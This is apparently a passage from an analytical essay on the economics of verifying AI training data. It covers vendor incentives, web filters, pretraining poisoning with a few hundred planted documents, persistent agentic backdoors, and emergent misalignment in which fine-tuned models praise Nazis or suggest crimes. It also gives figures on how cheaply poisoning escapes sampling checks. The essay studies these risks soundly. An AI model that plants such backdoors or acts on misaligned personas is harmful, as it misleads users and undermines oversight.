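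Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, applies the same reasoning to markets where cheap AI output resembles work that takes long human experience. In Cao's model, the producers with the highest costs leave first, which lowers average quality and therefore the price, and the lower price drives out the next group. The complaint that some vendors had AI write buggy replicas of websites suggests that something similar could happen with training data, but one complaint doesn't show that the market is collapsing.

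Better information would stop the decline. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) studies how people choose among AI systems of unknown quality, and in its model full disclosure eliminates adverse selection. Vendors could also offer a warranty. Suppose 5% of the careful vendor's tasks and 20% of the careless vendor's are faulty, and both promise to pay the lab $5,000 for each fault it finds. If the lab finds every fault, the promise raises the careful vendor's cost per task to $1,250 and the careless vendor's to $1,400, so the careful vendor can offer the lower price. If the lab finds only 80% of the faults, both costs come to $1,200, and the payment would have to be larger to give the careful vendor an advantage.

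Commodity markets have overcome doubts about quality before. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give the example of grain, where disputes were common until official grading and standard contracts made shipments comparable. Data will be harder to grade because inspecting it can mean copying it, which is not a problem with wheat. The value of a dataset also depends on what the buyer already has and wants to train, whereas wheat that is good for one baker is usually good for another.

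### Paying by the item

The way vendors pay workers can increase the number of faults. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. Strong rewards for the measurable part draw effort away from the rest. A vendor can easily count the labels a worker produces but has trouble seeing how much care went into them.

Suppose an annotator earns $15 per label. If she works carefully, she finishes six an hour, earns $90 and gets 10% of them wrong. If she rushes, she finishes ten, earns $150 and gets 20% wrong. The employer audits a random tenth of the labels, detects 80% of the errors among them, and fines her for each one it finds. The fine has to be about $536, or the pay for about 36 labels, to make rushing unprofitable. A fine that large would also cost a careful annotator about $26 an hour, because she still makes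 some mistakes. If the employer audited every label, a fine of about $54 would be enough, but the audit would cost ten times as much.

Hourly pay is the obvious alternative to paying per unit, and Holmström and Milgrom's analysis supports it when quality is hard to measure. It seems to be common for expert work. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that buyers of specially commissioned data usually pay an hourly rate plus the platform's fee, while per-unit prices are the norm where the units are clearly defined and similar in value.

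Hourly pay does not fully remove the pressure to rush. If an employer pays only for a task's estimated time, as in the earlier example, the hourly wage becomes a payment per item. A vendor may also pay its experts by the hour but sell the results by the task, so every hour of review reduces its profit.

### Harm to others and shared checks

External costs are a more basic problem, because a lab may know everything about its data and still ignore the harm to other people. Suppose a lab buys 100,000 tasks and could check them all for $50 million. At the same fault and detection rates as before, the check would find 8,000 of 10,000 faults and save the lab $19.2 million. The remaining $30.8 million would be justified only if those 8,000 faults would otherwise do at least that much harm to others. For a model with 100 million users, that is about 31 cents per user.

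That amount of harm seems plausible, but H is much harder to estimate than the cost of computation. It may not rise in proportion to the number of faults. A hundred tasks with the same loophole might teach a model little more than fifty would, and random errors may partly cancel out.

L could be negative for some faults. If users like flattery, a wrong label that rewards it could increase a lab's revenue while leaving users worse informed. A lab that cared only about revenue would not want to find that error, even if the check were free.

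Labs bear some of the cost of the harm they cause, since customers can leave and victims can sue. Cao gives the example of lawyers whom courts punished for filing briefs with citations that AI had invented. Cao reports that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because failing to check costs more than checking. Punishment works well there because each invented citation appears in a document that a lawyer signed. It is much harder to trace a chatbot's bad advice to a particular training item, or to show that a $500 check would have prevented it.

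Several labs may also benefit from a single check. If five labs buy the same RL task, a check is worth $192 to each and $960 to all five together. None will pay $500 for it alone, and each would like one of the others to pay. The vendor can easily solve this by doing the check itself and adding $100 to each lab's price, as long as the labs believe that it did the check.

Public datasets have no seller who could charge developers for an audit. A $500,000 audit that would save twenty developers $100,000 each might go unfunded, because it costs more than any one of them would save. Universities and foundations pay for some audits, but those budgets depend on funders' interests, which may not match what developers or the public need most.

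### What happens when liability falls

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, have worked out how liability affects spending on verification. Their model is about AI agents that companies have already put to work. A company chooses a verification budget B to minimise

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s(B)) × A.

C(B) is what the company spends on verification, A is the amount of work its agents do, and s(B) is the share of that work that people can verify. Alignment, τ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the agents do exactly what people intend. The company's loss from unverified work that goes wrong is ℓ, whether through lawsuits, insurance premiums or damage to its reputation.

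The best budget rises with ℓ and A and falls with τ. As ℓ approaches zero, the budget shrinks to the lowest feasible level, and other people bear the risk.

To see how fast this happens, suppose that a company's agents would do $100 million of harm without verification and that spending $B million verifies a share B / (B + 1) of their work.

| Share of the harm that the company pays for | Spending on verification | Share of work verified | Harm that remains |
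|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 million | 90% | $10 million |
| 25% | $4 million | 80% | $20 million |
| 4% | $1 million | 50% | $50 million |
| 1% | $0 | 0% | $100 million |

In this example, a company that pays for a quarter of the harm still verifies most of the work, so the shortfall is moderate. Verification collapses only when the company is liable for almost none of the harm.

Catalini and colleagues give a separate reason for underspending. One company's verification also produces precedents, tools and knowledge that others can use, so each company has an incentive to wait for others to do the work. The researchers show that companies verify too little whenever they bear less than the full social cost.

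Parts of this carry over to training data. In the model, a check costs more when the truth takes longer to emerge and when experts are expensive, and the same is true of RL tasks. Checking that −3 solves x² = 9 takes seconds, but finding out whether a business plan was any good may take years. The effect of scale probably carries over too, because a lab pays only once to check a dataset, while a faulty AI model can harm more people as its use grows.

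The collapse of the budget is harder to apply to training data. Catalini and colleagues' full formula for profit allows verification to increase the company's revenue, but they derive the collapse from a simplified problem that leaves revenue out. Even a lab with no legal liability wastes $2,400 of computation on a bad task and may end up with a worse product, so it would still buy any check that costs less than e × d × L. The model gives good reason to expect that labs will check training data too little, but little reason to expect that they won't check it at all.

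Liability may also be weaker for data than for agents. An agent that deletes a customer's files leaves a record. A faulty training item affects behaviour only through training, together with millions of other items, which makes it harder to hold a vendor or lab responsible for it. Later tests of the model may also catch the problem before it hurts anyone, so many faulty items never cause harm.

Checking data is worth more than the model's budget formula implies, because the corrections can be reused. Catalini and colleagues point out that when experts correct or score an AI system's output, they create labels that can train the next system. An expert who adds −3 to an answer key repairs one item and also produces an example of a common mistake. A lab that can reuse such corrections should be willing to pay more for them.

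### Reasons for labs to check without outside pressure

Erdil and colleagues argued from their $2,400 estimate that labs would soon spend much more on quality. Data and computation are complements, so each is worth more when the other is plentiful. A lab that spends $2,400 on running a task would be foolish to save money by buying a $100 task that teaches the model little. In August 2025 they predicted that within about a year labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task and would favour full-time experts over cheap contractors and automatically generated problems.

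Mechanize would profit if labs followed this advice, and the article ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs building such tasks. The argument could still be right, since wasted computation gives labs a reason to care about quality. But prices have not clearly reached the predicted level. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000. The $2,400 estimate also depends on the length of each attempt. If each attempt uses 100,000 tokens instead of 500,000, five runs cost $480 in computation, and a check that catches 80% of faults is worth $38 per task.

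Even if labs spend more on quality as they spend more on computation, the extra money may go to harder problems or more realistic software instead of checking. And the computing bill affects only L, so it gives labs no additional reason to look for faults that harm other people rather than themselves.

Repeat business is a better answer to the worry that vendors will cheat. A vendor that skips a $270 blind solve on each of 1,000 tasks saves $270,000. If keeping the lab as a customer is worth $1 million in future profit, cheating pays only when the chance of losing the lab's business is below 27%. Vendors have so few large customers that losing one would cost them a lot. But the risk to a vendor's reputation depends on labs discovering faults, so it gives vendors more reason to avoid impossible tasks, which fail visibly, than loopholes, which may look like progress.

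Buyers can also test data after they receive it. *Selling Training Data* (2026) analyses a buyer who already has private data and can choose how to combine it with a purchased dataset. A lab in this position can train a small model with and without the purchased data, then give that data less weight or leave it out if the results are poor. This limits the loss from a bad purchase, at least for faults that show up in the lab's own tests.

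Finally, a lab can bring the work in-house. It then doesn't have to buy data before seeing it, and no outside vendor can hide poor quality. Buying a stake in a vendor is a partial version of this. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list a 2025 deal in which Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, by far the largest data-related deal in their table.

Labs have other reasons to bring work in-house, such as secrecy, so these moves do not show that buyers distrust vendors' checking. An in-house manager who rewards staff for producing many tasks can create the same pressure to rush as a vendor that pays by the item. A faulty task also harms people outside the lab equally whether an employee or a contractor wrote it.

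### Contracts that test the vendor's claims

A lab that cannot inspect data before buying it can still make payment depend on the data it receives. Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026) designed an auction around this idea in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*. Each vendor states a price per sample and a measure of how noisy its data is. The buyer multiplies the two to get a score, and the vendor with the lowest score wins. The winner's pay depends on the runner-up's score, so a vendor cannot raise its pay by overstating its costs.

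A vendor can gain a lot by overstating its quality. Suppose the winner's samples cost $3 each to produce and have a true noise level of 4, which gives a score of 3 × 4 = 12, and the runner-up's score is 16. If the winner reports its noise level truthfully, the auction pays it 16 / 4 = $4 per sample. Suppose the buyer orders 1,000 samples at that price. The vendor receives $4,000 and spends $3,000, for a profit of $1,000. If it claims a noise level of 2 instead, the price doubles to $8 and the order halves to 500 samples, because the buyer thinks it needs fewer. The vendor still receives $4,000 but spends only $1,500, so its profit rises to $2,500.

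In Hu and colleagues' scheme, the buyer estimates the noise from the delivered samples and pays nothing if it is worse than the vendor claimed. In the example, lying becomes less profitable than telling the truth if the test catches the lie more than 37.5% of the time. The test does not have to be very reliable, because a vendor that fails it loses the whole $4,000.

A strict test can penalize honest vendors because the estimate is noisy. If the buyer rejects any result even slightly worse than the claim, an honest vendor fails about half the time. In the example, it loses $1,000 on average, so it will either stay away or understate its data's quality. If the test allows for chance and fails an honest vendor only 5% of the time, the vendor can expect to make $800. Hu and colleagues prove that with a test that becomes more accurate as orders grow, nearly truthful claims become nearly the best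 strategy for vendors.

They also simulated the auction with images that many people had labelled. Vendors differed in how many independent labels they supplied per image, which is hard for a buyer to verify because a vendor can reuse labels or hire people who make the same mistakes. Without a test, a vendor earned the most by exaggerating its quality as much as possible. It did best by understating its quality considerably under a strict test and only slightly under a lenient one.

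This is good evidence that a modest check can discipline vendors, if data quality works as the model assumes. Hu and colleagues treat quality as a single number that the vendor knows and cannot change, and they assume that the labels are right on average. If all the annotators drop negative roots, the average itself is wrong, and a test for noise may not reveal the error. The contract also cannot make the vendor pay for harm to third parties, because the most the vendor can lose is the payment and the cost of producing the data.

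Contracts like this can make a check worth more than the decision rule implies, because the rule treats the fault rate as fixed, and vendors who expect a test may take more care. Suppose a lab uses the $500 check on a random tenth of its tasks, at an average cost of $50 per task bought. If the risk of losing payment cuts the fault rate from 10% to 5%, the lab saves 0.05 × $2,400 = $120 per task bought, in addition to what it saves from the faults the check finds. A check that is too expensive to use on every task may therefore save more than it costs when used on a sample.

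### When paying for verification loses money

*NH-CROP* (2026) tested a strategy related to having buyers check whenever they are unsure, and found that it often lost money in simulated markets for language data. In each round, a platform sets a price for a dataset without knowing exactly what providing access will cost, including the cost of privacy risks. It can first pay for a better estimate of that cost. If a buyer accepts, the platform earns the price minus the true cost. It bears the expense of any verification whether or not the buyer accepts.

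The researchers compared several pricing strategies in five settings, one with invented data and four based on real text. Their proposed method pays for verification only when the expected gain is higher than that of the best option without it. The version with the best overall results paid for verification in 2.6% of rounds in the invented setting and never in the other four. Switching verification off gave the same or slightly better results.

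Under a different strategy, the platform bought information whenever it estimated that doing so would be valuable. The information changed the price in 40–57% of those rounds, but the purchase made money in at most 10% of them. The average return was negative in all five settings. A more accurate cost estimate helps only if it improves the price enough, and the platform was bad at predicting when that would happen.

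The information did have value. A hypothetical platform that received it free, and knew in hindsight when to use it, earned 43% to 86% more than one using a simple pricing strategy in the three settings for which *NH-CROP* reports the gain. Paying for verification also worked in some further tests where it was cheap and likely to affect the price, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers quadrupled its cost.

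These simulations model a platform that sells data and is uncertain about access and privacy costs, whereas a lab that checks RL tasks trains on them and is looking for wrong answers. The principle still applies to the lab. A check saves it nothing if it will train on the task whatever the result, so the people who order checks should decide beforehand what they will do with a task that fails. The principle also means that a lab that does very little checking may have good financial reasons. But the simulated platform bears all the costs it is uncertain about, which makes H zero, so the results cannot show whether a lab that saves money by not checking is passing the costs of faults on to other people.

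## Does checking pretraining text change how a model behaves?

Unchecked data creates an external cost only if its faults change what a model does to people. The effects of pretraining text are hard to detect because there is so much of it and later training may undo them. Developers' checks on this text also cost less per item than their checks on other training data, and they establish less.

### What web filters test

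Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers throw most of it away. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied five standard filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens and measured how much text each left.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of text left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a language classifier rates as English | 28.2% |
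| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| Common words | Pages with at least two uses of words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these rules and some similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

None of these filters tests whether a page is true, and neither do the privacy and safety filters that developers often add. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data.

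Quality classifiers come closest to judging content. To build one, developers ask a large language model to rate a sample of pages for educational value, typically from 0 to 5, then train a much smaller model to imitate the ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three of these classifiers on 100,000 web documents. They asked a language model to rewrite each document in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. Average scores rose on all three classifiers, and about 5–7% of documents went from failing to passing at a threshold of 3. These figures are rough because the rewriting model may have changed some content by mistake, but presentation clearly affects the classifiers' scores.

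The ratings that the classifiers imitate also seem too high. Human annotators scored 100 of the documents 0.77 points lower on average than the language model did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked documents whose scores had changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for other documents.

Topic and social background affect the scores too. Science pages score among the highest, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Filters may therefore keep a polished page that contains a false claim and remove a clumsy but correct one.

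*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which describes a system for cleaning web text, warns that the system does not verify facts and may keep misinformation. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a further step, running a misinformation classifier on websites that its developers already considered high-quality. The classifier probably helps with hoaxes, which tend to have a recognisable style. It is less likely to catch a wrong dose in a sober medical article, because the wording around the number would be the same if the dose were right.

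Developers may also come to filter less. Mohri and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that, with enough computation, the larger ones predicted new text best after training on the unfiltered sample. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually helped. The researchers estimate that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text might give better results than filtered text at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 700 times what a trillion-parameter model would need to train on the pool once.

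These results measure a model's capability, specifically how well it predicts text. They still matter for behaviour, because a developer that no longer needs filters to improve capability would have to justify paying for them on safety grounds alone.

### What a random sample can establish

Developers can estimate the share of faulty documents by checking a random sample. If a share p of the corpus is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in n documents is

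(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the upper bound at 95% confidence. This matches the 3% that Zhu and Kang got from 100 clean decisions. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean documents. If each check costs $15, like the ten-minute expert review described earlier, checking 100 documents costs $1,500 and checking 3,000 costs $45,000. The cost does not depend on corpus size, because 3,000 clean documents give the same bound for a billion pages as for a million.

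A sample of web pages probably contains errors, but it can still be used to measure how common they are. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) sampled 10,000 documents from each source and used a language model to label each document as having factual errors, having none, or having undefined factuality. A sample that large measures an error rate of 5% to within about half a percentage point, provided the model's labels are right. If a checker finds no errors in n documents but notices only a share d of the errors present, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). A checker who misses half the errors would therefore need to find none in 6,000 documents to establish a bound of 0.1%.

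A low overall fault rate can also hide a serious problem. Suppose one page in 100,000 is about a particular drug, and all of those pages give the wrong dose. They add only 0.001% to the fault rate, and ruling out a rate that low would take a sample of 300,000 pages with no faults. Sampling pages about the drug separately would reveal the problem almost at once, but only if someone thought to check that topic.

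Planted documents are even harder to find. If 250 of them are among a billion, a random sample of one million has a 78% chance of containing none. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, a developer would have to check about 12 million documents, at a cost of roughly $180 million, and the checker would still have to recognise the planted document.

### A few hundred planted documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that 250 planted documents can be enough to change how a model behaves. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100.

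The largest models needed no more planted documents than the smallest, even though they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Another likely reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the planted documents.

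When a corpus grows tenfold, an attacker needs no more documents than before, but a developer who relies on samples has to check ten times as many documents to have the same chance of finding one of the attacker's.

General corruption follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts clean text. They found that

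Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model's size and the length of its training. If a were 1, halving the corrupted share would halve the damage, and if a were 2, it would cut the damage to a quarter. Here the share is what counts, and a random sample measures shares well. Sampling is therefore much better suited to faults that make a model generally less capable than to those that plant a hidden behaviour.

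Souly and colleagues planted a fairly harmless behaviour, producing gibberish, and did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training (the fine-tuning, preference learning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant). In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger's effect.

Newer evidence is more worrying. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a harmful hidden behaviour planted in pretraining could survive all three kinds of post-training on clean data. The behaviour persisted more strongly in larger models, although the largest tested had only 4 billion parameters.

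### False medical claims

False medical information in a model's training data could affect anyone who asks it about medicine, not only people whose conversations contain a hidden trigger. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack that put such information into a popular training dataset. AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency, reports that even a small amount could produce a harmful model. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

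In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 100 million tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But it isn't clear that an attack on a larger corpus would need the same percentage. True claims on other pages can counteract a false claim about a drug, so the false claim's share of the text about that drug probably matters more than its share of the whole corpus. For a rare disease covered by few pages, a small number of false pages might be enough for an attack to work.

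A model that repeats one of these claims gives harmful advice because it has learned something false, not necessarily because it has become less honest or less inclined to help. Checking documents for truth would be most useful against this kind of fault, but the standard web filters don't do it. The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes on the web, because an attacker can make many documents support the same falsehood, while careless writers tend to make different mistakes.

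### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some developers filter out true text because it is dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering, and tested them on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge.

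A blocklist of technical terms flagged the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained two or more of them. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of pretraining and cleared about 47% of them, which suggests that a blocklist alone discards a lot of harmless science.

The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model. The whole filtering run used 80 H100s, a chip widely used for AI, for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. A training run of this size takes roughly 20,000 chip-hours, so filtering needed about 14% as much chip time. The gap probably arises because much of the filtering work, such as searching for words, doesn't keep the chips busy.

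The expert work behind the filter cost more than the computing. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the filtering run would cost about $5,800. O'Brien and colleagues cite more than $200,000 for creating the datasets and tests behind the benchmark they used. That benchmark also supplied the documents for their blocklist. Other developers can reuse that work, but a filter for a new subject would need its own experts.

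The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on the biology questions when they could not compare the answer options. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant text. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred training steps, but the filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

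The filtered models could still answer dangerous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web may therefore regain much of what the filter removed. Adding a safeguard after pretraining helped, but no combination of filtering and safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on deliberately false biology, expecting it to strengthen the effect of filtering. It didn't clearly help, and it often raised scores on the biology questions. They suspect the false documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better, without giving them a coherent set of false beliefs. False text evidently doesn't always do as much damage as one might expect from Alber and colleagues' experiment.

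Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. They removed medical text, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computation. When they removed only the medical words and passages within documents, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation.

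### Text about AI

These filters target what a model knows. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examines whether pretraining text can also affect what a model tends to do. The web contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns to predict such text might act the same way when told it is an AI assistant.

The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% model-written documents. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other. Each model answered 4,174 questions by choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action. The added documents described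 situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. The ordinary model chose it 45% of the time, and the model trained with added bad examples chose it 51% of the time. Both rates are close to chance, so neither is good evidence of a general preference for misaligned actions. The fall to 9% is stronger evidence that training text changed the model's behavior. Training on matching situations can't fully explain the fall, because the rate fell about as far on the unmatched questions. A loss of ability can't explain it either, because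 a model that understood the questions less well would move toward 50%.

The researchers got these results by changing how suitable the text was for training, and checking it for truth would not have produced them. An accurate research paper about deceptive AI would pass a truth check, yet the blocklist might remove it, and many of the documents that improved behaviour were fiction. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones, which suggests that a developer with a limited budget might improve behaviour more by writing new documents than by checking existing ones.

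The study has important limits. The researchers trained each model only once, and they tested the models by having them choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting as an agent. The models with added good examples also scored 2–4 percentage points lower on average across seven capability tests after post-training.

### What survives later training

The benefits of the good examples largely survived fine-tuning and preference training, which were identical for both models. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned action on 34% of the matched questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, which now plays a large part in training leading models.

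After post-training, however, the model that had seen extra bad examples chose fewer misaligned actions than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may target bad behaviour more easily if the model is already familiar with it.

O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies of toxic language with similar results. Models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour, even after safety training. They suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, such as an obscure laboratory method, which a model can get from only a few documents but can't work out from general reading. They suspect it doesn't work on dispositions such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge and can appear even if the model has never read an insult. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to limit broad areas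 of knowledge better than narrow behaviours.

The distinction is useful but probably too sharp, because removing discussion of AI from pretraining text did reduce misaligned choices before post-training. Removing knowledge also doesn't always interfere with later safety training. Models trained on text with individual passages removed learned when to refuse medical questions better than the model trained on unfiltered text, although Rathi and Radford had worried that a model that knew little medicine might not learn this.

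Later training can also undo some of the benefits of filtering. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), an image generator trained without any unsafe images still produced unsafe output 16.6% of the time. Fine-tuning it on only safe images raised this to 25.3%. Language models may respond differently, but the result is a reason to test behaviour again after every stage of training.

Testing two filters all the way through pretraining requires two full training runs, or about 40,000 chip-hours at the size Tice and colleagues used. That is roughly 14 times the compute O'Brien and colleagues used to run their filter. Changing only the end of pretraining takes less compute. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples in the last 1% of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they added examples throughout.

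Good pretraining text does not seem to protect a model from bad data later. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports a related result from small models trained on artificial tasks. The share of misaligned data in pretraining had little effect on how broadly misalignment spread after fine-tuning on an easy task, although earlier exposure seemed to matter for a harder one. A developer that has carefully filtered its pretraining text therefore still has to check its much smaller fine-tuning datasets.

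## How many wrong examples does it take to misalign a model in fine-tuning?

Jan Betley and colleagues first demonstrated emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with replies that contained security holes. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the replies did not mention the flaws. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to programming.

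Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% were misaligned on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% is the better guide to how widely the behaviour had spread.

Betley's team also trained models on two comparison datasets, and neither caused broad misalignment. One had secure replies to the same tasks. The other had the same insecure replies, but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. A reviewer who looked only at the code could not have told this dataset from the harmful one. The team's explanation was that giving someone flawed code without a warning suggests malice, unless they asked for it.

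### From bad code to bad advice

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then tested whether other kinds of wrong reply had the same effect, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field, it also wrote separate sets of correct replies, obviously wrong replies (such as telling someone never to see a doctor) and subtly wrong replies.

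Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the wrong datasets made it misaligned, but fine-tuning it on the correct ones did not. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned only on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

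Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent and replaced with new samples. Subtle errors are still the bigger worry for a developer, since finding them takes a reviewer who knows the field.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on wrong data, then turned each one up or down. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which is normally most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o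 misaligned, and turning it down in the misaligned models made them behave better.

They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever makes the training replies more likely. A shift toward a malicious character makes thousands of wrong replies more likely at once, but the model also picks up the character's other habits. After OpenAI rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, some mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

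The experiments that turn features up and down are good evidence that these features affect behaviour, but they don't show that the persona account is complete. Domingues and colleagues describe two competing explanations, one based on the intent the data implies and the other on properties of the training process. Researchers have tested the two on different models and data, so nobody knows which is right.

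### What share has to be wrong?

Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was wrong. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared at 25%, or 1,500 examples. With insecure code, it took 75%, or 4,500 examples, and the effect was mild.

The toxic persona feature became more active with far fewer wrong examples, at only 5% of the data, when behavioural tests still found no misalignment. A developer could use this increase as an early warning, but measuring it requires access to the model's internal activity, and the increase does not in itself harm anyone.

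*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) reports a similar experiment on GPT-4o, with 35 training jobs of 6,000 examples each. The jobs used five ratios of correct to wrong data in code, finance, health and law. The table gives the share of answers to general questions that a judging model rated as evil.

| Wrong data | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors | Code, obvious errors |
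|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 25% or 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% | 0% |

Health is missing because the paper's health table repeats the finance figures. The zeros are also uncertain. A rate of 2.3% would be one bad answer in 44, and if each model gave only 44 answers, a model with no bad answers could still have a true rate of up to about 7%.

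Ouyang and colleagues write in their abstract that 10–25% wrong data harms performance but not moral alignment. In their conclusion, however, they write that even 10% causes "a dramatic drop in both technical performance and safety". Their alignment figures support the abstract.

The claim about performance is also shaky. With 10% wrong data, 3% of the code replies were poor or dangerous, compared with 4% for the original GPT-4o. The share of finance replies rated excellent fell from 89% to 16%, but the researchers never fine-tuned a model on entirely correct data, so fine-tuning itself may have caused the fall, for example by teaching the model to give shorter replies.

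Ouyang and Jin work for Invisible Technologies, which sells data services and would benefit if developers believed that a few errors can ruin a model. This is a reason to rely on their measurements rather than their conclusion. At least for code, their measurements broadly agree with OpenAI's that a very large share of the examples must be insecure before standard questions detect misalignment.

### Misalignment that standard questions miss

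A fine-tuned model can seem aligned on standard questions but give misaligned answers when prompts resemble its training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions at most 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the training data. With only 20% insecure code, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment appeared even with 5% insecure code.

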